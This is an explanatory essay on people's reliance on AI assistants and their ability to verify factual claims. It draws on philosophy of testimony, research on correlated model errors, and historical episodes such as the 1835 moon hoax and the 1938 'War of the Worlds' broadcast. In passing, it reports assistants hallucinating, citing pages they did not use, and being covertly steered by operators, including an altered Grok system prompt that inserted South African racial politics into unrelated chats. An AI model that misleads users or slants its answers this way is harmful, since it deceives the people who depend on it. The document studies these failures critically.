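# Reliance on AI assistants and people's capacity to verify factual claims

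## What it means to rely on an AI answer and to verify it

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The term also covers the AI features of search engines, such as AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above or among its search results. People now ask these systems questions that they once looked up in a newspaper, a reference book or a page of search results. Search engines used to return a list of pages for the reader to choose from, whereas an assistant returns a finished answer, often with links, and the user can accept it without opening any of the links.

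AI assistants are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. The companies that run them can also alter their answers on purpose. How much either matters depends on what users do between reading an answer and acting on it.

### How an assistant produces a factual answer

Every AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Its developer trains it by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Facts that recur in the text affect those numbers, so the model can complete "The capital of Uganda is" with "Kampala" without looking anything up. It has no entry for Uganda that anyone could inspect. Where the training text was thin or contradictory, the model still produces fluent sentences, and engineers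 call the false ones hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations persist because developers grade models on tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Training ends on a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, and most assistants can search the web for later information. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also request a search. The system then rewrites the question as a search query. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to an outside search company, then send a narrower query after it receives the results. The system adds text from the retrieved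 pages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates its answer from that combined input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Google describes much the same procedure for AI Overviews and for AI Mode, its conversational search. The model issues several related queries at once, and Google's ordinary search index and ranking systems supply the pages. The same systems choose the results beneath an Overview. A reader who doubts the Overview can see whether it misreports those results, but they are a weaker check than a source the reader finds another way.

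*VeriCite* (2025), a paper on making citations more reliable, distinguishes two ways to add links to an AI answer. The model can write citation markers as it generates the text, or the system can draft the answer first and then match its statements to passages from the retrieved pages. Either way, a citation can be correct, in that the page supports the claim, even though the model drew the claim from its training and never used the page.

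van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which of them switched the citation on or off. Much turned on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, which ought to matter most if the citation reported where the answer came from, was not among the most decisive factors. The experiment covers one small model and short factual questions, so large commercial assistants may work differently. For a reader who opens the page the distinction hardly matters, since the page either supports the claim or does not. It matters for the reader who never follows the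 link (researchers call following it click-through) and takes its presence as proof that the answer came from somewhere.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and users usually cannot see it. Many of these instructions are mundane. Lawfare quotes one from an earlier Claude model about leaving out bullet points when the user asks for none. But a few lines can change the character of an assistant. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), the system prompt required a chatbot to keep answers short and always link to its sources. For half the participants, the prompt also described the chatbot as "a warm, friendly assistant" that used emojis. A company can rewrite such a prompt quickly, without retraining the model, and does not have to publish it.

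### Who the operator can be

An operator is whoever controls what an assistant is trained or told to say. The obvious operator is the company that built the model, which can both train it and give it instructions. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude using a long statement of how it should behave. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put it at more than ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.5.

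A business that deploys someone else's model is also an operator. It writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets it control the assistant's searches with lists of web domains. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. A state becomes an operator when it directs either kind of company.

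*Claude's Constitution*, the statement by Askell and Carlsmith that Anthropic uses in training, reserves "operator" for those who build on Anthropic's platform and treats Anthropic separately. The wider sense, which includes the makers, is more useful for asking who can influence beliefs, because the makers have the most control. The distinction does matter for promises, however. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, but this does not extend to products that other businesses build on OpenAI models. The underlying worry is stealth persuasion, in which an assistant argues for a position during ordinary use without saying that it has instructions to do so.

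### Reliance, scepticism and verification

Relying on an assistant means letting its answer determine what one believes or does. Reliance is not a fault in itself. Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about automation in general and called the two errors misuse and disuse. The same paper notes that overreliance is typically unintentional.

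To avoid both errors, a user needs discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which researchers measure by accuracy on both kinds. Someone who rejects everything an assistant produces will never accept a false claim but has no discernment. A lack of discernment is easier to miss in someone who accepts everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who follow every suggestion of a highly accurate system will score well, though they are merely complying with it.

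Studies also define overreliance differently, which affects the rates they report. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when people gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. By that definition, the teams were misled 1.7% of the time, while they missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice. A study that counted every acceptance of a wrong answer, including by people who did not know the answer beforehand, would usually report more overreliance from the same behaviour.

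Reliance is only the last link in a chain. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin separate it from two things that come before it. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with at least one other source, and a person can attempt it without succeeding. Each can occur without the next:

- A person may doubt an answer and not check it.
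- A person may check and fail to find the error.
- A person may find the error and rely on the answer anyway.

A person can also reject an answer on a hunch, without finding anything wrong with it. Several of these behaviours look the same to an observer. If a volunteer in an experiment gives the assistant's wrong answer as their own, the experimenter cannot tell from the answer alone whether the volunteer never questioned it, questioned it but did not check, or checked it against an inaccurate page. These cases need different remedies, since a warning label can help only the volunteer who never questioned the answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measure reliance but few measure scepticism directly, so changes in scepticism are often guessed from changes in reliance.

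A reader may doubt an answer because of what it says, such as a figure that looks absurd or contradicts something the reader knows. The reader may also doubt it because they know that assistants tend to make mistakes on that kind of question, such as those about legal citations or company policies. This knowledge is important because a hallucination may contain nothing that looks odd, and then nothing else can prompt a check.

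### The capacity to verify

Checking an answer requires a reason to doubt it, the skill to check it, access to an independent source, and enough time. An invented example shows how each of these can be missing. Ana has found a cheap flight abroad for next month, but her passport expires in four months, so she asks an AI assistant whether she can still enter the country. The assistant answers that she can, because a passport only needs to be valid for the length of the stay, and links to a travel site. The country actually requires passports to be valid for six months from the day of arrival.

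Ana needs a *reason to doubt* the answer, and nothing in it provides one. It is clear, polite and plausible, and it describes a rule that some countries have. She may hesitate if she remembers a friend being turned away at a border, or if she knows that entry rules differ by country and change often. Otherwise, she won't think to check the answer, even though she has the skill, an internet connection and a free evening.

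If Ana does hesitate, how much that helps depends on her *skill*. A practised checker would use lateral reading, which means leaving a source to see what others say about it, and would soon reach a government website. Ana might instead paste the assistant's wording into a search box and find pages about other countries that seem to agree. She might also reach the official page but misread "six months" as the longest permitted stay. Either way, trying to verify the answer would leave her more confident of a mistake. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online for more information increased people's belief in false news.

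*Access* can fail even though the web is full of pages, because Ana needs a source that did not get its information from the one she is checking. The travel site behind the link may be where the error began, and another assistant may draw on the same site. The embassy's page may be offline or in a language she does not read. Citations do not reliably lead to an independent source either. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored about 760,000 citations from ten models and judged that 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question, and that 30.6% misrepresented the cited page.

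Time is also limited, since the fare lapses in ten minutes. The answer may also have touched on visas, vaccinations and onward tickets, each of which needs a separate check. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, and conclude that nobody can realistically check them all. Users therefore have to choose what to check, and for that they need a reason to doubt one answer more than another.

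A failure at any of these four points is enough to let the error through. Ana could also succeed at all four and still book the flight, if she reads the embassy's rule, decides the page must be out of date and follows the assistant's answer instead.

### How to read the size of an effect

Studies of reliance mostly report their results in one of two units. A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus another. If 10% of one group accept a false claim and 15% of another group do, the difference is 5 percentage points. The larger figure is also 50% higher than the smaller, and headlines often report that number instead. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical trial in which language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a difference of more than 60 percentage points.

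Ratings of trust or strength of belief have no natural percentage, so researchers often express those effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people in a group spread around their average. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues took 1,197 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 602, so someone ten minutes slower or faster than the average was nothing unusual. To express an effect in this unit, one divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them:

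effect = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

In the same experiment, for example, participants rated the warmth of the friendly chatbot at 5.66 on average and that of the neutral one at 4.78, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviations were 1.04 and 1.24, or roughly 1.14 combined, which makes the effect about 0.77 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person in the friendly group gave a higher score than about 78% of the neutral group. That figure would be 58% with an effect of 0.2 and 50% with no effect. A weakness of this unit is that the same raw difference counts as a larger effect among people whose scores vary less.

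Researchers have used these measures to study how much people rely on assistants for facts, whether they can catch a wrong answer, and whether operators can exploit the gap between what people accept and what they can check. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Someone who accepts every answer may come to little harm if the answers are nearly always right, and an operator who slants answers gains little unless the slant also changes what users believe.

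## When it is reasonable to accept an answer without checking it

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine or foreign countries from what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony, and since the eighteenth century they have argued about when a hearer may believe it without checking. They developed their theories for human speakers, and the theories fit an AI assistant imperfectly because no particular person vouches for what it says. Still, the central question in these theories is what a hearer needs to know about a source, and users can ask the same question about an assistant.

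### Trust as something earned or as a default

In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, David Hume argued that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. He thought we also learn from experience that people mostly have good memories, tend to tell the truth and are "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood", which explains why their reports are usually accurate. How much we should believe a report therefore depends on how accurate reports of that kind have been. Hume thought we should be suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, have a stake in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.

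By this standard, a user may trust an assistant on the kinds of questions it has usually answered correctly. That record can be hard to collect, because users don't always find out whether an answer was right. Someone who asks how to fix a printer soon learns whether the advice worked, but may never discover that the assistant gave the wrong date for a medieval treaty. Hume's warning signs are also less useful with an assistant, because it can give a false answer without hesitation, and only the company behind it has a reputation to lose.

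Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, held that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. His reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, was that humans are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when not to believe it. This view can account for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel, or a small child who believes a parent, even though neither has the evidence of past reliability that Hume seems to require.

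Critics reply that Reid's view permits gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook containing what appears to be a report in English that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but has no idea whether the aliens tend to tell the truth. A first-time user of an assistant is in a similar position. Reid's default depends on speakers tending to be honest as well as hearers tending to trust them, and it is not certain that an assistant tends to be honest. Someone who has used the same assistant daily for a year is better placed, but only because they have begun to build the record of its reliability that Hume wanted.

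### Depending on those who know more

Neither philosopher expected hearers to confirm everything for themselves, and Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that they could not. He believed, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". The same limit applies to scientists, and Hardwig described a physics article with 99 authors that reported 47 rare particle events. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data about 50 more, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

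Hardwig concluded that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. He argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Even when doctors disagree, he advised patients against reading up on the problem and then making their own diagnosis.

This is the best defence of the user who never opens a link, but it applies only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence and the layperson has grounds for thinking that this person did the work. When an assistant accurately reports a health agency's advice, the user is relying on such a chain. When it generates an answer from its training alone, the user usually cannot trace the chain, and if the answer is a hallucination, there is no chain to trace. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is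 acting in bad faith. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- **Arguments.** A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies can reflect mere polish, which every assistant has.
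- **Agreement from other experts.** This counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently.
- **Appraisals by third parties**, such as degrees and licences. For assistants the nearest equivalents are test scores and outside audits, which average over many questions.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cited a review of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
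- **Track record.** Goldman thought this might be the novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will see whether the astronomers were right.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgment this way. Users of an assistant are at least better placed to judge its track record than the jurors Goldman discussed, who cannot look into an expert witness's past cases. Users can test the assistant as often as they like with questions they already know the answers to.

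Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, focus more on what hearers actually do than on what they ought to do. They propose that people constantly monitor what others tell them, mostly without noticing, much as pedestrians on a crowded street watch for collisions. This vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and ordinary trust depends on it. A good informant has to be both competent and benevolent, and either can vary with the subject. In their example, a woman called Joan is usually worth believing about Japanese prints, but her word counts for less if she is trying to sell the print in question.

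Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and people often fall back on a general impression. In one study that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. A user could form a similar general trust in an assistant that is fluent, courteous and right about a recipe, and may then extend that trust to its answer about an election.

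Benevolence is harder to assess in an assistant, which may have no intentions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids this problem by setting out conditions a system must meet for professionals to rely on it, without attributing beliefs or motives to it. One condition is that users can evaluate what the system offers. The operator does have motives, however, and can play Joan's part.

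### A rule for when to check

These accounts explain when trust is reasonable in general, but a user also has to decide which of today's answers to check. A simple rule is to check when

chance of error × chance that a check catches it × loss if wrong > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $50, a five-minute check catches 80% of errors, and the user values those five minutes at $2. With an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × $50 = $4 on average, so it is worth making. If a newer version is wrong only 2% of the time, the saving drops to 80 cents, and the user should stop checking. For 1,000 such users with one question each, the results are:

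| | 10% error rate | 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a $2 check | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Do users check? | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 20 |

If an assistant's wrong answers fall from 100 to 20 and people stop checking them, the effect on how many errors get through depends on how many the checks used to catch. If checks caught 80% of errors, 20 would get through both before and after the improvement. If they caught 90%, the number would double from 10 to 20, and if they caught only half, it would fall from 50 to 20.

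The users are still better off by their own reckoning. In the table's example, checks and losses together cost them $3,000 with the old version and $1,000 with the new one. Failing to check can therefore be a sensible use of time, provided the user checks more when more is at stake. It is not always what some psychologists call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. At a 2% error rate, a $2 check is worth making once the possible loss exceeds $125, so a traveller about to spend $600 on a flight should still look up the passport rule.

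*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which early checks find the obvious errors, and finding deeper ones takes more work, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert. If better assistants mainly stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining errors will be harder to find, which weakens the case for checking further. The model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes the option of ignoring the AI altogether. When checking takes more than a certain amount of effort, it is never the best choice in that model, and readers decide between trusting the AI and ignoring it.

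*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) describes a market with two AI models, one wrong 20% of the time and a more expensive one wrong 13% of the time. When fewer than about a quarter of users would lose a lot from an error, the market does best with the cheaper model and more checking. Above that share, the more accurate model is worth its price.

All of these calculations need an error rate, which users seldom know. An average of 2% could mean 2% on every subject, or almost no errors on most subjects and 30% on a few.

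### Errors that many users share

The rule concerns one user and one answer. Suppose instead that a million people have the same question, and each asks a different acquaintance who is wrong 2% of the time. About 20,000 of them get a wrong answer, and almost anyone they mention it to can correct them. If they all ask one assistant that is also wrong 2% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the average error rate is the same, but on one question in 50 they are all misled and no friend or colleague has the right answer. Actual assistants vary their answers somewhat, so real cases fall in between.

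*AI-Augmented Research* shows how such an error could become the accepted view in a field. In its model, a share *s* of papers just report the AI's answer, and the rest are careful papers that are each right with probability *q*. Readers believe the answer most papers give. When the AI is wrong, correct papers make up (1 − *s*)*q* of the total, which is more than half only if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*). If careful papers are right 70% of the time, this limit is about 29%. Above it, the majority answer is right only when the AI is. If peer reviewers also pass only half of the careful papers that disagree with the AI, the limit falls to about 5%.

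*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result with a different model. When one global AI system replaces several specialised ones that pool people's information, learning about at least one thing gets worse.

An obvious remedy is to ask a second assistant, but Goldman's analysis of agreement shows when that is futile. Suppose sources X and Y both assert a claim. Together they multiply the odds that it is true by

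[P(X asserts it, if true) ÷ P(X asserts it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

If Y would agree with X just as often when the claim is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. On this principle, a guru's thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's own opinion. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Disciples who chose their guru carefully, for instance, would give a newcomer some reason to trust the guru. That exception would hardly apply to two language models that repeat the same mistake because they were trained on the same web pages.

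The evidence suggests that assistants partly resemble the disciples, in that they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. Typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting may overstate the problem for factual questions, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

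Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model errs on 10% of false claims and another on 5%. Both would err on 0.5% of the claims if their errors were unrelated, and on 5% if the weaker model shared all of the stronger one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers, which here would mean that both err on 2.1%. Consulting the stronger model would then expose 79% of the weaker one's errors, compared with 95% if their errors were unrelated. That is still useful for a check that takes a few seconds. The experiment used 15 open models, some of them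 very small, and an earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The figure for today's leading assistants could therefore be worse.

Choosing a model from a different family barely helped in the experiment. Also asking the model about the opposite claim helps somewhat. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, also agrees that 61 is the greater number. One of those answers must be wrong, and a user can see that without knowing which. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes this test.

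### Why a good record does not rule out steering

AI assistants make unintentional errors, including ones that several assistants share, where there was little training text or the question is hard. An operator that deliberately steers an assistant's answers chooses which subjects the errors affect, and will naturally choose those in which it has an interest, such as its own products, a rival, a regulation or an election.

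This makes overall accuracy a poor guide. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time, and its operator then makes it give wrong answers on one subject that accounts for one question in a thousand. Its accuracy falls to 97.9%, a drop that no ordinary user would notice. Someone who checked 500 randomly chosen questions would have about a 61% chance of never meeting the subject. But the chance of error on that subject is 100%, and anyone who put 2% into the checking rule would have accepted a wrong answer without checking it.

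The second term of the rule can fail as well. An answer may mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, so checking each sentence won't reveal the problem. An operator can also restrict which sites the assistant searches, so that the citations support a slanted answer. Clumsy steering is easier to catch. In 2025 an altered system prompt led Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. A slant that appeared only when users asked about that subject would have been much harder to notice.

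The older theories handle sources with a stake in the answer better than the arithmetic does. Hume distrusted witnesses who had an interest, Hardwig thought we need not defer to experts who have one, and Sperber and colleagues would discount Joan's opinion of the print she is selling but still trust her opinion of the others. For a user, this means asking who runs the assistant and what they stand to gain from a particular answer, and checking answers that could benefit them more readily than the assistant's record alone would justify.

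A second assistant is also more useful against answers slanted to serve an operator's interests than against honest mistakes, as long as its own operator has different interests. Two companies' assistants may repeat the same error about a medieval treaty because they were trained on the same web pages, but the companies have no shared reason to praise one company's phone. This protection disappears when one government directs both companies, or when the companies agree on the subject, such as how strictly to regulate AI. Goldman made the same point about experts, arguing that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect than one person's bias.

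### Whether other people's checking is enough

The rule leaves out the benefit a check can have for people other than the one who makes it. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If so, careless listeners benefit from the vigilance of more careful ones. In the earlier example, a $2 check at a 2% error rate saved the user an average of 80 cents. If each error caught also spared two other users a $50 loss each, the average saving would be $2.40, and the check would be worth making for the group. But the person who spends the $2 would still recover only 80 cents, and so would have an incentive to leave the checking to others.

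Sperber was replying to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned how much listeners' vigilance keeps speakers honest. Psychologists have found that people are bad at spotting lies, which suggests that something else keeps speakers honest. Sperber and colleagues accept that liars rarely give themselves away by their behaviour, but they think vigilance works mainly by matching trust to the speaker, the subject and the situation.

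Relying on other people's checks is reasonable only if someone does check and everyone else learns the result. The first condition is easier to meet when many people get the same wrong answer. If a million people ask a question and only one in 10,000 checks the answer, there are still 100 checks, whereas a question that 50 people ask will probably get none. The second condition is harder to meet because conversations with an assistant are private. Readers of a newspaper all see the same mistake and can all see the correction, but a user who catches an assistant's error may just close the window, and the next person gets the same wrong answer. If the operator deliberately steered the answer, complaining to the operator is of little use, so users depend on journalists or researchers to test the assistant and publish what they find.

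Relying on accurate AI answers may also do slower harm by reducing what a community knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add a little to their community's knowledge when they work things out for themselves. Accurate AI advice gives each person a good reason to make less effort, but nobody takes the loss of shared knowledge into account. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains good. More accurate AI therefore leaves people worse off past a certain point.

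*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses how much depends on that sharp cut in effort, a condition that summaries of the model often leave out. The model also concerns learning in general rather than fact-checking. But there is some evidence for the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues point to studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. People used to correct each other in public on these sites, and anyone who wanted to check an assistant's answer might look there.

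## How people judged claims in the eras of print and broadcast

Before the web, people learned about distant events mainly from print and, starting in the 1920s, radio and later television. Historians know a good deal about what these audiences read and heard, but much less about whether they checked it, because someone who compared two newspapers left no record of doing so. The surviving evidence is mostly letters and marginal notes by educated readers, stories about famous hoaxes and, from the 1930s, surveys, which usually asked people which sources they trusted.

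### Why early readers did not trust print by default

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian of science Adrian Johns argued that readers in seventeenth-century England could not assume, as modern readers do, that every copy of a book was the same or that the person named on the cover had written it. Printers pirated popular works, altered them and put false names on title pages. They also corrected pages partway through printing, so two copies of one edition could differ. Readers elsewhere in Europe faced similar problems. Soon after Galileo published his first telescope observations in 1610, an unauthorised Frankfurt edition appeared with crude copies of his moon pictures, so readers who used them to judge his claims did not see the evidence he had published.

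Readers judged a book's claims partly by the people behind it. The title page usually named the printer or bookseller, whose reputation a buyer might know. The Stationers' Company, the guild of the English book trade, kept a register of who had the right to print each work. For most of the period from 1662 to 1695, the law also required a licence before printing, though a licence showed only that an official had not objected to the contents. In science, the author's personal standing mattered a great deal, and the Royal Society in London licensed books itself.

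In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the book Johns was attacking, Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press itself had made texts more reliable. Scholars in different cities could now discuss the same page, and printers could issue lists of errors. Abraham Ortelius, who published an atlas in Antwerp, used corrections from readers across Europe in later editions. Printing could also spread a mistake, as when London printers left "not" out of the commandment against adultery in a 1631 Bible. Johns replied that print became reliable only because people made it so, through trade rules, policing and personal trust.

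The two historians disagree more about the cause than about what readers did. Both draw mostly on scholars, printers and astronomers, so neither can say much about how people who bought cheap almanacs decided whether to believe them.

### How checking moved from readers to institutions

Footnotes let readers trace a claim to its source. Anthony Grafton's *The Footnote* (1997) describes their history and gives a large place to Pierre Bayle's dictionary of 1697. Bayle had first planned to catalogue the mistakes in other reference works, and he surrounded his short articles with long notes that quoted and criticised his sources. But readers needed a good library to check those sources. To readers without one, a footnote showed only that somebody could check the claim, much as an unopened link does in an AI answer.

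Readers of encyclopaedias relied on editors to choose experts and keep the articles up to date. In *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964), the physicist Harvey Einbinder compared editions of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found hundreds of articles that its editors had carried over from editions at least half a century old. Anyone who owned two editions could have made the same comparison, but it was a great deal of work for one person.

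Newspapers also took on some of the checking. The *New York World* opened a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play in 1913 to handle complaints, and in 1972 the *New York Times* began to print corrections in a regular place. Readers of a corrections column learn about mistakes they would never have found, but only if someone notices the mistakes and the editors print a correction. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, asked people who appeared in American newspaper stories to identify factual errors in them. He reported in 2007 that the newspapers had corrected only about 2% of the stories with errors.

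### The moon hoax of 1835

In August 1835 the *New York Sun*, a two-year-old penny newspaper, ran six articles about discoveries on the moon. It credited the discoveries to Sir John Herschel, an eminent astronomer who really was at the Cape of Good Hope with a large telescope, and said it was reprinting the articles from the *Edinburgh Journal of Science*. The articles described a lens 24 feet across that magnified 42,000 times. Herschel had supposedly used it to see forests, beavers that walked on two legs, and people with wings like a bat's. The author was almost certainly Richard Adams Locke, the *Sun*'s editor.

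Edgar Allan Poe wrote in 1846 that fewer than one person in ten had disbelieved the story, and that a professor of mathematics in Virginia had told him he did not doubt it. Several newspapers reprinted the story. The *Sun* announced during the series that it was selling more than 19,000 copies, but people may buy a paper for a story they think is nonsense. Nobody counted believers, and Poe was not a neutral witness, because he had published his own tale of a trip to the moon that summer and had suspected Locke of borrowing from it.

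A reader could not ask Herschel, because a letter to the Cape and back took months. But simple arithmetic would expose an error in the story, as Poe pointed out. The moon is about 240,000 miles away, so a telescope that magnified 42,000 times would show it as if from 240,000 ÷ 42,000, or about 5.7 miles. The articles described the colour of a small bird's eyes, but nobody can see even the bird at that distance. The *Edinburgh Journal of Science* had also ceased to exist under that name a few years earlier, though few New Yorkers knew enough about Scottish periodicals to notice.

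According to later accounts, which may be legend, scholars from Yale travelled to New York to see the Scottish original and gave up after the *Sun*'s staff sent them from one office to another. In the usual account, the hoax was exposed when Locke told a reporter for another newspaper, the *Journal of Commerce*, which was preparing to reprint the articles, that he had written them. On 31 August James Gordon Bennett, who edited the rival *Herald*, named Locke in print. The *Sun* never clearly retracted the story, and told its readers in September that it would wait for the British papers to confirm or deny it. If anything protected readers, it was the interest competing papers had in exposing the hoax.

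### The "War of the Worlds" broadcast

The best evidence on how a broadcast audience checked a claim comes from Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. The American network CBS broadcast the play on 30 October 1938. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) describes how the play unfolded. An announcer introduced it, and then listeners heard a weather report and dance music. About 12 minutes in, a news flash reported that a flaming object had fallen on a farm in New Jersey. Fictional astronomers, officers and a "Secretary of the Interior" then described the fighting. Within 45 minutes, the Martians had left their planet, defeated the army and occupied parts of the country.

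CBS identified the programme as fiction four times, but the second announcement came about 35 minutes after the first. Many people missed the opening because they were listening to a popular ventriloquist on another network and changed stations when a singer came on.

Frank Stanton, a researcher at CBS, wrote a questionnaire that night, and interviewers began using it the next morning. His survey became one of the main sources for *The Invasion from Mars* (Cantril, 1940), a study by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. Cantril also used a national poll by George Gallup's organisation, the American Institute of Public Opinion, and interviews with 135 listeners.

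In the CBS survey, 63% of those who tuned in late took the programme for news, compared with 20% of those who heard it from the start. Broadcasting's *Lessons from The 'Mars Invasion'* (1940), a trade-magazine extract from the study, reports that 33 of the 54 people who made this mistake despite hearing the introduction thought that real news had interrupted the play. Taking such interruptions for real news had been correct a few weeks earlier, when networks broke into programmes during the Munich crisis.

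Cantril sorted the interviewed listeners by whether and how they had checked:

- **Some found the problem in the broadcast itself.** One noticed that people "moved 20 miles in a couple of minutes", and another recognised the plot from science fiction magazines.
- **Some successfully checked another source.** They tried other stations or looked up the programme in the newspaper.
- **Some checked but went on believing.** Most often they looked out of the window or went outside. One saw a street full of cars and concluded that people were fleeing. Another saw no cars and concluded that the roads were blocked. When a husband found music on another station, his wife replied that Nero had fiddled while Rome burned.
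- **Some did not check.** They were too frightened to think of it, thought it pointless or felt they had to act at once. Others had misunderstood the danger, including a listener who assumed that the "Martians" were Germans.

People in the first two groups stayed fairly calm, while the others tended to panic or freeze. Calm people may have been better at checking, so this does not prove that checking kept people calm.

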